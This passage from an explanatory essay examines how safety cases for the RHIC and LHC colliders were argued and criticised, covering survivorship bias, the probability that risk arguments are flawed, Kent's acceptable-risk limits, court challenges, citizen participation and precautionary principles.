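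Jaffe and colleagues noticed that this limit could fail too. If strangelets lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, those made in space would decay harmlessly. But one made at RHIC would have time to stop in matter and begin growing. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) describes other ways the limits could fail. Jaffe and colleagues reply that anyone free to assume unusual enough physics can get around every limit, and that doing so doesn't make strangelets more likely.

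The reply is fair, but it removes the main attraction of the cosmic ray argument, which was that people could rely on it even if they distrusted the theory. Kent reports that the reviewers first presented the cosmic ray limits as sufficient by themselves, and withdrew this claim after he criticised it. Their revised paper rests the case for safety mainly on the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist and that RHIC couldn't make them.

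### Survivorship bias

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different gap in RHIC's safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody could have observed anything else. Suppose natural disasters had destroyed 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets. People on the surviving planets would look back on billions of years without such a disaster, just as they would if planets were perfectly safe. They would be wrong to conclude that they had little to fear. RHIC had been running for about five years before anyone closed this gap.

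Tegmark and Bostrom first look for evidence that does not depend on human survival. Astronomers can see that no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and that many stars are more than ten billion years old. Most of those objects could have been destroyed without harming anyone on Earth. Such evidence can help assess the risk from black holes and strange matter but not from vacuum decay, because the expanding bubble would reach us at the same moment as the light that revealed it.

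For vacuum decay they use the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles destroy regions of space at a constant rate, with an average survival time of *τ*, the share of regions that remain after time *t* is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*). When *τ* is short, few regions last long enough to contain planets that form late, so most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that if *τ* were less than 1.1 billion years, an observer would have less than one chance in a thousand of living on a planet as young as the Earth. They conclude that natural disasters of this kind strike at most about once in a billion years, or 10⁻⁹ a year. They also take from the Brookhaven review that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would.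 The limit on the risk from colliders is therefore:

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² a year

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objects that a planet's formation date is usually no evidence of how often disasters destroy planets. An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If the danger is constant from then on, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first five billion years as one that formed early. The objection is good for most disasters but weaker for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the regions where later planets might have formed. Vacuum decay is the only collider danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom need the formation date.

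Kent's other objection is harder to answer. Under the Brookhaven reviewers' more cautious assumptions, disasters from natural causes might be only ten times as frequent as those from a collider, so the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody has shown that the chance of those assumptions being correct is less than one in a trillion. The figure of 10⁻¹² is therefore only as reliable as several assumptions that are much less certain.

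### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues generalise this problem. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they assume that their argument is sound. Let *X* mean that the disaster happens and *A* that the argument is sound. The experts' calculation gives P(*X*|*A*), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, while P(*X*|not *A*) is the probability if it is not. A government needs to know P(*X*), the probability of disaster allowing for the chance that the argument is unsound.

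A disaster can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is unsound, and never both, so:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given that one. Applying this to each part gives:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose that experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Their argument looks very solid, and a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then:

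P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. A more precise calculation, or a lower figure such as 10⁻¹², would therefore hardly change the total. Neither would a claim that the disaster is impossible, since the experts could be wrong about that too.

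Ord and colleagues use the rate at which biomedical journals retract papers to argue that one in a thousand is not too high an estimate for the chance of a flaw. Journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retraction rates are only a rough guide to flaws in safety reports. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than biologists, and some retractions are for fraud, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

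The probability of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and it can make an enormous difference. In the example, keeping the other two numbers the same gives:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

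A flaw in a safety argument does not make the feared mechanism real. Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case for RHIC, but their finding did not make strangelets more likely to exist. Investigators should therefore ask what other reasons they would have to think the activity safe if their main argument failed. At RHIC, several unlikely things would still have to be true about strange matter for a disaster to happen. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody had given a good enough reason to think a disaster at the LHC would be very unlikely if the main argument failed, and that the LHC's safety report should not settle the question.

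### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, such as Newton's, and builds a model with the asteroid's position, speed and mass. The model also includes choices about what to leave out, such as the pull of other planets. The astronomer then calculates the path. Ord and colleagues require only that the theory and model be adequate for the purpose, since Newton's theory is good enough for many predictions even though it is not exactly right. They break down the probability that the argument is sound like this, where *T* means that the theory is adequate, *M* that the model is, and *C* that the calculations are correct:

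P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M*|*T*) × P(*C*)

If, for example, the theory and the calculations each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, and the model has a 99 per cent chance, the argument has about a 98.8 per cent chance of being sound. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the model, so it makes sense to check the model first.

Theory failures are the hardest to anticipate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat out of the Earth to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have included heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it. The Brookhaven review may also contain a theory failure. Its discussion of black holes assumes that gravity keeps its familiar strength at tiny distances, and it calls strong quantum gravity in any foreseeable accelerator a "pipe dream". Within about two years, other physicists described how extra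 dimensions could make it possible at the LHC.

The best-known model failure in this field is Castle Bravo, a US hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to contribute most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. An error as large as Bravo's could have exceeded the lowest safety factor in the 1946 Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere if the report's assumptions had been less pessimistic.

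Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result. Studies suggest that about 1 to 2 per cent of the drug doses given in hospitals are wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts are more careful than hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation.

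Long arguments give such errors more opportunities. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to get from cosmic rays to their limit for RHIC. Suppose each step has only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

This is more than a million times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year that Dar and colleagues calculated. But the comparison can mislead, because many possible errors would not matter. Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values throughout, and Jaffe and colleagues thought that more realistic ones would reduce the ten-year limit from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻²¹. A mistake of a factor of ten in one step would not change that conclusion, but a wrong assumption about how long strangelets last could make the calculation irrelevant. Investigators therefore need to look for assumptions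 like this one as well as check the arithmetic.

### How Giddings and Mangano combined their arguments

Physicists can reduce the danger of argument failure by adding arguments that would still work if the original one were wrong. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) does this for the LHC, beginning with evaporation. In quantum mechanics, heavy objects decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. A black hole formed by colliding ordinary particles has no property that ordinary particles cannot carry away, so no such law protects it, and it should disappear in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. This reasoning does not depend on the details of Hawking's original derivation, which included assumptions that physicists now doubt.

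Giddings and Mangano then suppose instead that black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. As a charged black hole passes through matter, it loses energy and slows down. The Earth can stop those with a mass of up to about 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV, the unit physicists use for collider energies), and the Sun can stop much heavier ones. Cosmic rays would have been depositing black holes in both for billions of years, and both still exist.

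The LHC could therefore be dangerous only if black holes were stable and lost their charge. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a slower one from the LHC might stay. This leaves the same gap in the cosmic-ray argument as fast strangelets do. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate, since both processes follow from similar quantum principles. They assume it happens anyway and calculate how quickly such a black hole would grow.

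Whether a black hole made by the LHC could destroy the Earth before the Sun does depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, even a black hole growing as fast as possible would take longer to destroy the Earth than the Sun will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would create black holes that stopped inside white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, and destroyed them. With one extra dimension, for example, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun might last only a few thousand years, but astronomers have observed white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Because the two ranges overlap, there is no distance at which the LHC could destroy the Earth before the Sun does.

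Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest possible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They also allowed for most high-energy cosmic rays being heavy nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another limit, but that limit would fail if cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei and the expected high-energy neutrinos were missing or behaved unusually. Nobody had measured those neutrinos in 2008.

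### Why the arguments must be independent

Suppose each of three arguments has one chance in 100 of failing, and the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is then one in a million. If there is also one chance in 1,000 of a mistake that would ruin all three, such as a faulty shared measurement, the chance that they all fail rises to just over one in 1,000. A fourth argument that used the same measurement would barely reduce it.

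The arguments about evaporation and charge are not independent, but here the connection helps. If the quantum principles behind evaporation are wrong, black holes probably can't lose their charge either, so the argument from the Earth and the Sun would apply. Arguments used this way need not be independent, as long as the failure of one doesn't make the next more likely to fail. Ord and colleagues praise the paper for backing up each argument with another that applies if the first fails.

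Several of these arguments could still fail for the same reason. The same two physicists wrote all of them, and the arguments about charged and neutral black holes both require cosmic rays to have produced enough black holes. The evidence from the survival of the Earth and the Sun is also subject to the bias that Tegmark and Bostrom identified. White dwarfs avoid this bias, since people would still be alive if distant ones had disappeared.

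Johnson, a law professor, is suspicious of how the safety case for the LHC changed. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make black holes. After theorists showed otherwise in 2001, a CERN group argued in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate. A pioneer of the theory questioned evaporation in 2004, and CERN commissioned the work that led to the argument about white dwarfs. Johnson thinks this pattern could mean people were looking for reasons to support a decision they had already made. In 2010 John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on the safety review, told *Physics World* that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion".

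The pattern can also be a sign of people responding properly to criticism. Giddings and Mangano kept the argument about evaporation and asked what would happen if it were wrong. Their motives matter less than whether others can find a mistake. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger remained, and according to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points.

Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later extended the argument to a proposed 100 TeV collider, which would have about seven times the LHC's design energy. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and considered ways of making them in space that earlier physicists had overlooked. They ruled out the production of stable charged black holes. Each large increase in energy requires a new calculation because the earlier one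 covers only the masses that the earlier machine could produce.

The LHC has run at 8 and then 13 TeV without causing a disaster. This is good evidence against a disaster that would happen immediately and in almost every run, but much weaker evidence against a black hole that grows slowly. In one scenario that Giddings and Mangano examined, with two extra dimensions, a black hole would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. The ages of white dwarfs therefore remain more informative than the collider's record.

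### Whether argument failure proves too much

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could mean that the risk is lower than the experts think, as well as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. The effect is reversed for an estimate close to certainty, where doubts about the argument bring the probability down. For a risk of 10 per cent, a small chance of error makes little difference.

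This answer shows which way the estimate should move but not how far. If the experts have been so cautious that most of their mistakes would exaggerate the danger, the chance of disaster after a failure may be only slightly higher than their original figure. But the assessors should have to show this, because people easily believe that their own errors are harmless.

Another objection is that every argument might be wrong, so the method would forbid everything. The pencil example answers part of this, since nobody has a reason to think that dropping the pencil is more dangerous than holding it. People can also reliably estimate very small probabilities when they understand the process well. Otherwise, as Yudkowsky has pointed out, nobody could run a lottery. When the chance of failure is too large, investigators can reduce it by finding more arguments. Whether the remaining chance is small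 enough is a separate question, on which people's values differ.

Some defenders of the LHC made a similar objection less seriously. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the collider might make dragons that would eat people. He meant that quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny probability. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had described a specific way the collider might produce a black hole, rather than relying on that general fact. There is no comparable mechanism for producing dragons.

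Ord and colleagues also apply their method to themselves. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should simply accept the experts' figure of 10⁻⁹. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the corrected figure of 10⁻⁶ is right, the average is:

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still about 100 times the original estimate, so even someone very sceptical of the method should be reluctant to take one in a billion at face value.

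### A procedure for checking

Other people should first redo any important safety argument from the original data, writing their own calculations, because someone who checks another person's work line by line can easily accept the same mistake. This is the best protection against calculation errors, but it can't reveal a faulty theory if everyone uses the same one. If the method also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, investigators can compare those predictions with what actually happens.

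Other researchers should then look for separate lines of argument, preferably based on different theories and kinds of evidence. For RHIC, these included the properties of strange matter, earlier searches in accelerators and the survival of stars. Researchers should list the assumptions behind each argument so that readers can see which ones it shares with the others.

Finally, Ord and colleagues recommend setting up two opposing teams, an idea they take from the physicist Francesco Calogero. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, while a red team tries to show that the danger is real. The teams criticise each other's work, revise it and repeat the process. Ord and colleagues believe that methods like these could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, though they have no measurements to support this.

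Opposed teams are especially useful where neutral experts are scarce. All five members of CERN's safety review group for the LHC came from its own theory division, and CERN says that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Kent wants experts with no stake in an experiment to take part in the safety review, long before the machine is ready. In a small field, it may be impossible to find enough people who are both qualified and neutral. It should be easier to assign some qualified people to look for faults and reward them if they find one.

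The results also have to reach the people who decide. Kent acted as an unofficial red team for RHIC, and his criticism led the reviewers to revise their paper. But he understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

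## How small a chance is small enough, and who decides

Investigating a hypothetical danger usually produces an upper limit on the probability of disaster, and someone then has to decide whether that limit is low enough. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, who had headed the Chicago laboratory of the atomic bomb project, said he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. According to Buck, he said calculations had put the chance slightly lower.

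It is hard to see what calculation Compton could have meant by his figure of three in a million. Kent points out that the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere gives no probability, and no results from which anyone could work one out. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and said it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck's account. If so, the figure shows roughly what risk to humanity one senior scientist would have accepted to have the weapon in wartime, though it is not evidence of how dangerous the bomb was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone works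 out at about 7,000 expected deaths.

### Counting expected deaths

Kent does the same calculation for RHIC, the Brookhaven collider, using a world population of six billion. The limit that Dar and colleagues drew from supernovae, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, gives:

(2 × 10⁻⁸) × (6 × 10⁹) = 120 deaths

The limits that the Brookhaven reviewers drew from the survival of the Moon give very different results, depending on their assumptions:

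| Evidence | Limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, on the most favourable assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| The Moon, on the most cautious assumptions Kent considers | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the supernova limit, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. People do accept personal risks of this size, such as an American's chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of dying in a shark attack in a given year.

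Kent defends multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of deaths with two standard principles of risk analysis. One is that killing *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as killing one. The other is risk aversion, which means a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent is confident that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argues that a risk is negligible only if the expected deaths are well below one, so the probability must be well below one in six billion, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

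Risk aversion is the easier principle to reject. Someone might prefer the gamble to the 120 certain deaths because very probably nobody would die. But people usually accept a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of a much larger one, as they do when they buy insurance, and anyone who makes an exception for the end of the world should be able to explain why.

### A bound is not an estimate

The figure of 120 is an upper limit. The true risk could be anything below it, and Kent says that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. The limit also depends on how much evidence exists. If the Moon were a thousand times younger, its survival would give a limit a thousand times higher, but the collider would be no more dangerous.

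Kent therefore tests whether a bound is strong enough evidence by asking whether people would still go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound allows. If they would, the bound is sufficient by itself. If not, they need another reason to believe the experiment is safe, such as the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets. Most of the published bounds for RHIC failed this test, which is a criticism of the reassurances and not evidence that the machine was dangerous.

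The lunar bounds are also weaker than they look. Kent explains in a note added in 2015 that they correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime. The chance of none would then be *e*⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so the Moon's survival would not be surprising. To rule out a risk with 95 per cent confidence, the expected number must be three, since *e*⁻³ is about 5 per cent. That makes each limit three times as high.

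### Limits borrowed from radiation protection

Kent gets a much stricter standard from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators of a disposal site to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million a year. Kent takes a typical accident of this kind to kill about five people. If killing six billion people is at least 1.2 billion times as bad as killing five, the acceptable probability must be at least 1.2 billion times lower:

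10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

The supernova limit for RHIC, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is about two million times higher.

This counts only people alive today. The Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. If ten billion people were alive at any time during that period, each living for a hundred years, the number of future lives would be:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷

That is ten million times the present population, which tightens the limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. In support, Kent notes that the Board wanted future generations to have at least as much protection as people now. But the Board meant people who would be alive to suffer from leaking waste. Counting people who would never exist is a further step, and Kent admits that it is unclear who would bear that loss. He suggests that readers ask themselves whether killing everybody would be far worse than killing almost everybody.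 Those who think it would not be have little reason to accept the stricter limit.

Kent's standard also depends on his comparison with radiation protection, an unusually cautious field, and he claims only that the reassurances about RHIC were inconsistent with "at least some established policy". More seriously, nobody could demonstrate by calculation that a risk was as low as 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of an error in the argument would be far greater. Taken literally, the limit would rule out any experiment for which someone had described a conceivable mechanism of disaster, unless there were overwhelming reasons to think the mechanism did not exist.

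### Whether strict limits would stop useful science

Some people told Kent that his limits were utopian and would halt colliders and much else. He answers that nobody has tried to meet them. In his view, more theoretical research, begun early and perhaps combined with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk from RHIC considerably. He accepts that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting work. He also thinks people should reconsider the limits if they prove impossible to apply consistently, but he wants to see specific examples first.

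Above all, he wants people to agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment. Otherwise the decision depends on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory consults, and the public may reasonably suspect them of defending a decision already made. This is good advice even for someone who thinks 10⁻¹⁵ is far too strict, because people would also trust a looser limit more if nobody had chosen it to suit a machine that was about to start.

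Another objection is that Kent ignores benefits, and he partly agrees. Research at RHIC might lead to a discovery that saved a great many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But then the physicists should have argued that the experiment was worth the risk, instead of calling the risk negligible.

Officials at Brookhaven and CERN also discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural one. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, so the test sets the limit at about 10⁻⁹ a year. The supernova bound for RHIC narrowly fails it. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. People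 may also be able to deflect asteroids.

### How the physicists' reassurances changed

According to Kent, whose criticisms prompted the changes, the first version of the Brookhaven review was far more confident than its numbers justified. Its lunar limits were ten times weaker than those in the table, yet the reviewers described two of them, about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a limit of one in 10,000 allows 600,000 expected deaths. The reviewers also wrote that the supernova limit, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, was 10⁸ times lower than safety required, which implies that a one in five chance of destroying the Earth every year would be safe. Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, because their own limit on the chance of disaster would rise to 1 over that time.

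Kent later guessed that the reviewers had been misled by a tiny number, the Moon's chance of surviving if a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain. In that case, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of survival would have been about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

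The reviewers improved their calculations, removed the reassuring descriptions, and wrote that they did not attempt to decide "what is an acceptable upper limit". The revision was more accurate, but the physicists had declined to judge how much risk was acceptable, and the laboratory had no agreed standard for doing so.

CERN avoided the problem by giving no probabilities for the LHC. Its chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. Johnson recounts how the conclusions grew stronger as they passed from one group to the next. The physicists who studied black holes found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", CERN's safety group then wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee called the result "proof". Johnson acknowledges that the public may mistake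 a bound for an estimate, which is a fair reason to be careful with numbers, but without a number nobody can check a risk against a limit agreed beforehand.

### Why the courts did not decide

Courts can stop activities that endanger life. In 1946 a US appeals court overturned a judge's refusal to halt coal mining that might have made railway tracks sink, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But in 1997, when opponents tried to stop the launch of Cassini, a spacecraft carrying plutonium, a federal court in Hawaii considered the estimated probabilities and let the launch go ahead.

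*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023) describes the main American case against the LHC. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several American bodies. They asked for an order to stop the collider and for four to six months to examine its forthcoming safety review. They relied mainly on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions". The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States had provided only limited funding and did not control the machine. She said the dispute belonged in the political process.

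Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. The appeal judges ruled that he had no standing, or right to bring the case, because he had shown only a speculative fear and not a credible threat of harm. They added that an American order could not stop CERN from running a collider in Europe. CERN has legal immunity in its member states, and a Swiss court reportedly dismissed another suit for that reason. As far as Arvidsson could find, no court anywhere ruled on whether the LHC was safe.

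Standing is especially hard to establish for hypothetical risks, because a plaintiff has to show that the threat is real before the court will hear the case, and whether it is real is the matter in dispute. Standing is even harder to establish for future generations, since any harm to them is bound to look hypothetical today.

Johnson thinks judges would have struggled even if they had heard the evidence. Almost everyone qualified to testify had some connection with the experiment. The safety case also depended on physics that the LHC might itself reveal, such as the number of extra dimensions. With one extra dimension, a stable black hole might consume the Earth in 300,000 years, but with five or more it would take billions. And judges could not have relied on a tiny calculated probability, because the chance of a mistake in the assessment was much larger.

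### What judges could examine

Judges who cannot assess the physics can still assess the people and organisations that vouch for it. Johnson would have them consider a laboratory's culture, its internal politics, and whether the assessors' careers depend on the answer. He would also have them consider how complicated the safety argument is, because a longer argument requires more choices of data and assumptions, and bias can affect each one. He finds reasons to be sceptical of CERN's assessment on these grounds, but doesn't conclude that the LHC was dangerous.

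An organisation's record could also be useful evidence. In 2007 a magnet unit for the LHC burst during a test because its designers at Fermilab, an American laboratory, had missed what the laboratory's director called "some very simple balance of forces", and four engineering reviews had not caught the mistake.

Johnson also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. In one book, the physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent" and thought people could rely on the experts, but she also blamed the financial crisis partly on experts who had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest. Randall noticed the tension and wrote that she did not quite know how to resolve it. The comparison is fair but proves little, since physicists may understand particles better than bankers understood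 derivatives.

Arvidsson proposes a similar review, which need not take place in a court. The reviewers would ask whether the existing risk assessment was reliable enough, given who produced it and whether flawed or incomplete knowledge might have affected it. They would not estimate the risk or choose between scientific theories. He thinks that an outright ban would seldom be appropriate, because many legal systems protect the freedom to do research, but that reasonable doubts about the assessment could justify a restriction.

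Both proposals let outsiders find weaknesses without claiming expertise in physics. But nearly every large laboratory has ambitious staff and complicated arguments, so a hostile judge could always find grounds for suspicion. A badly run organisation can still produce a sound safety case. The reviewers' most useful power would therefore be to order an independent reassessment, which could settle whether the weaknesses mattered.

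### Experts and citizens

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that ordinary people should help decide which catastrophic risks are worth taking, because ordinary people will bear the risks. The small field that studies such risks depends heavily on a few very rich donors and is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp object that its members hold unusual views about the value of technological progress and of the far future, and that multiplying these values by uncertain probabilities makes personal preferences look objective. That criticism applies to Kent's limit of 10⁻²², which depends almost entirely on how much future lives count. However, Kent shows his working and says that policy should follow the majority view.

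Cremer and Kemp also expect democratic groups to make better judgements. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with mathematics and computer models that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. Democracy may also protect people from dangerous responses to a risk. Governments have often used emergencies to seize powers and keep them, and they could use the threat of human extinction to justify almost anything. Cremer and Kemp would therefore put proposals to assemblies of citizens who have time to study and debate them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching action.

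Those examples all involve dangers known to be real, so they are weak evidence about how citizens would handle a danger that may not exist. Variety helps a group when each member knows something relevant, but most people know nothing about whether a microscopic black hole would keep its electric charge. Voters acting in their own interest also might not protect people who will live thousands of years from now.

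One argument for leaving the decision to experts is that a vote cannot change whether strangelets exist. Experts can also recognise when someone has answered an objection, while a frightened public may keep demanding proof that no scientist could give. Cremer and Kemp mention the common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur, whose 2010 article Arvidsson discusses, argue that when many studies fail to support a feared harm, people should accept the general trend. They think CERN did this properly and that its studies removed the need for further precautions. Arvidsson doubts that people should take such a trend at face value. Many studies are much less reassuring if they share the same assumptions or come from the same small community.

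The physicists at Brookhaven were better qualified than anyone to calculate the limits for RHIC, but their expertise did not qualify them to call a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable. This suggests that experts without a stake in the experiment should assess the danger, and the public should decide in advance how much risk to accept and for what benefits. Kent has made similar proposals.

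The two tasks are hard to separate completely. The limits Kent derives from the Moon's survival range from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on how cautious the assumptions are. Physicists can explain what each limit assumes, but deciding how far to trust an untested assumption when everyone's life depends on it is partly a value judgment. A citizens' assembly could make that judgment without doing any physics, for instance by requiring the assessors to use the most cautious assumption they cannot rule out. Under that rule, the lunar limit for RHIC would have been no stronger than 10⁻⁵, and the case for safety would have had to rely mainly on the theoretical arguments.

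## What to do while the question is open

Investigating whether a technology is dangerous can take years, and people who want to use it must decide what to do in the meantime. They can go ahead while researchers study the possible danger. They can slow down, for example by using the technology on a small scale first, and economists have modelled how gradual such a start should be. Or they can stop until a stated condition is met, as biologists did with some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s.

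A moratorium, or agreed halt, may end on a set date or when a condition is met. If it has a set date, it expires even if nobody has learned anything about the risk, and if it depends on a condition, it can last forever because nobody can meet it.

### The Rio and Wingspread principles

People who want to stop or slow an activity before anyone has proved it dangerous usually appeal to a precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the idea partly to past mistakes by regulators. For example, they often disregarded the possibility that asbestos caused lung disease because it was unproven, and by the time scientists proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

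Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This version is weak because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify what governments should do.

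About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They said people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. They also put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity, and asked for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

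Under the Rio principle, officials could not have refused a cheap safety review of the Brookhaven collider on the grounds that strangelets were unproven. The Wingspread principle would have required the laboratory to make the case for safety before switching the machine on.

### Sunstein's two principles

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed two narrower principles. One, which he sets out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He takes the idea from finance. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that costs too much to extract. Owning the land lets her mine the gold if the cost falls. Option value is what keeping that choice open is worth to her.

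Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". For climate change, acting first means cutting emissions before anyone knows how bad the damage will be. For a new technology, it usually means holding back, because people can still build it later but may not be able to recall an organism that has escaped and multiplied.

Caution about irreversible losses needs limits, because every loss is irreversible in one sense. If a company delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody can use that oil during those years. Sunstein also warns that there may be irreversible harms on both sides of a decision, including harms caused by regulation.

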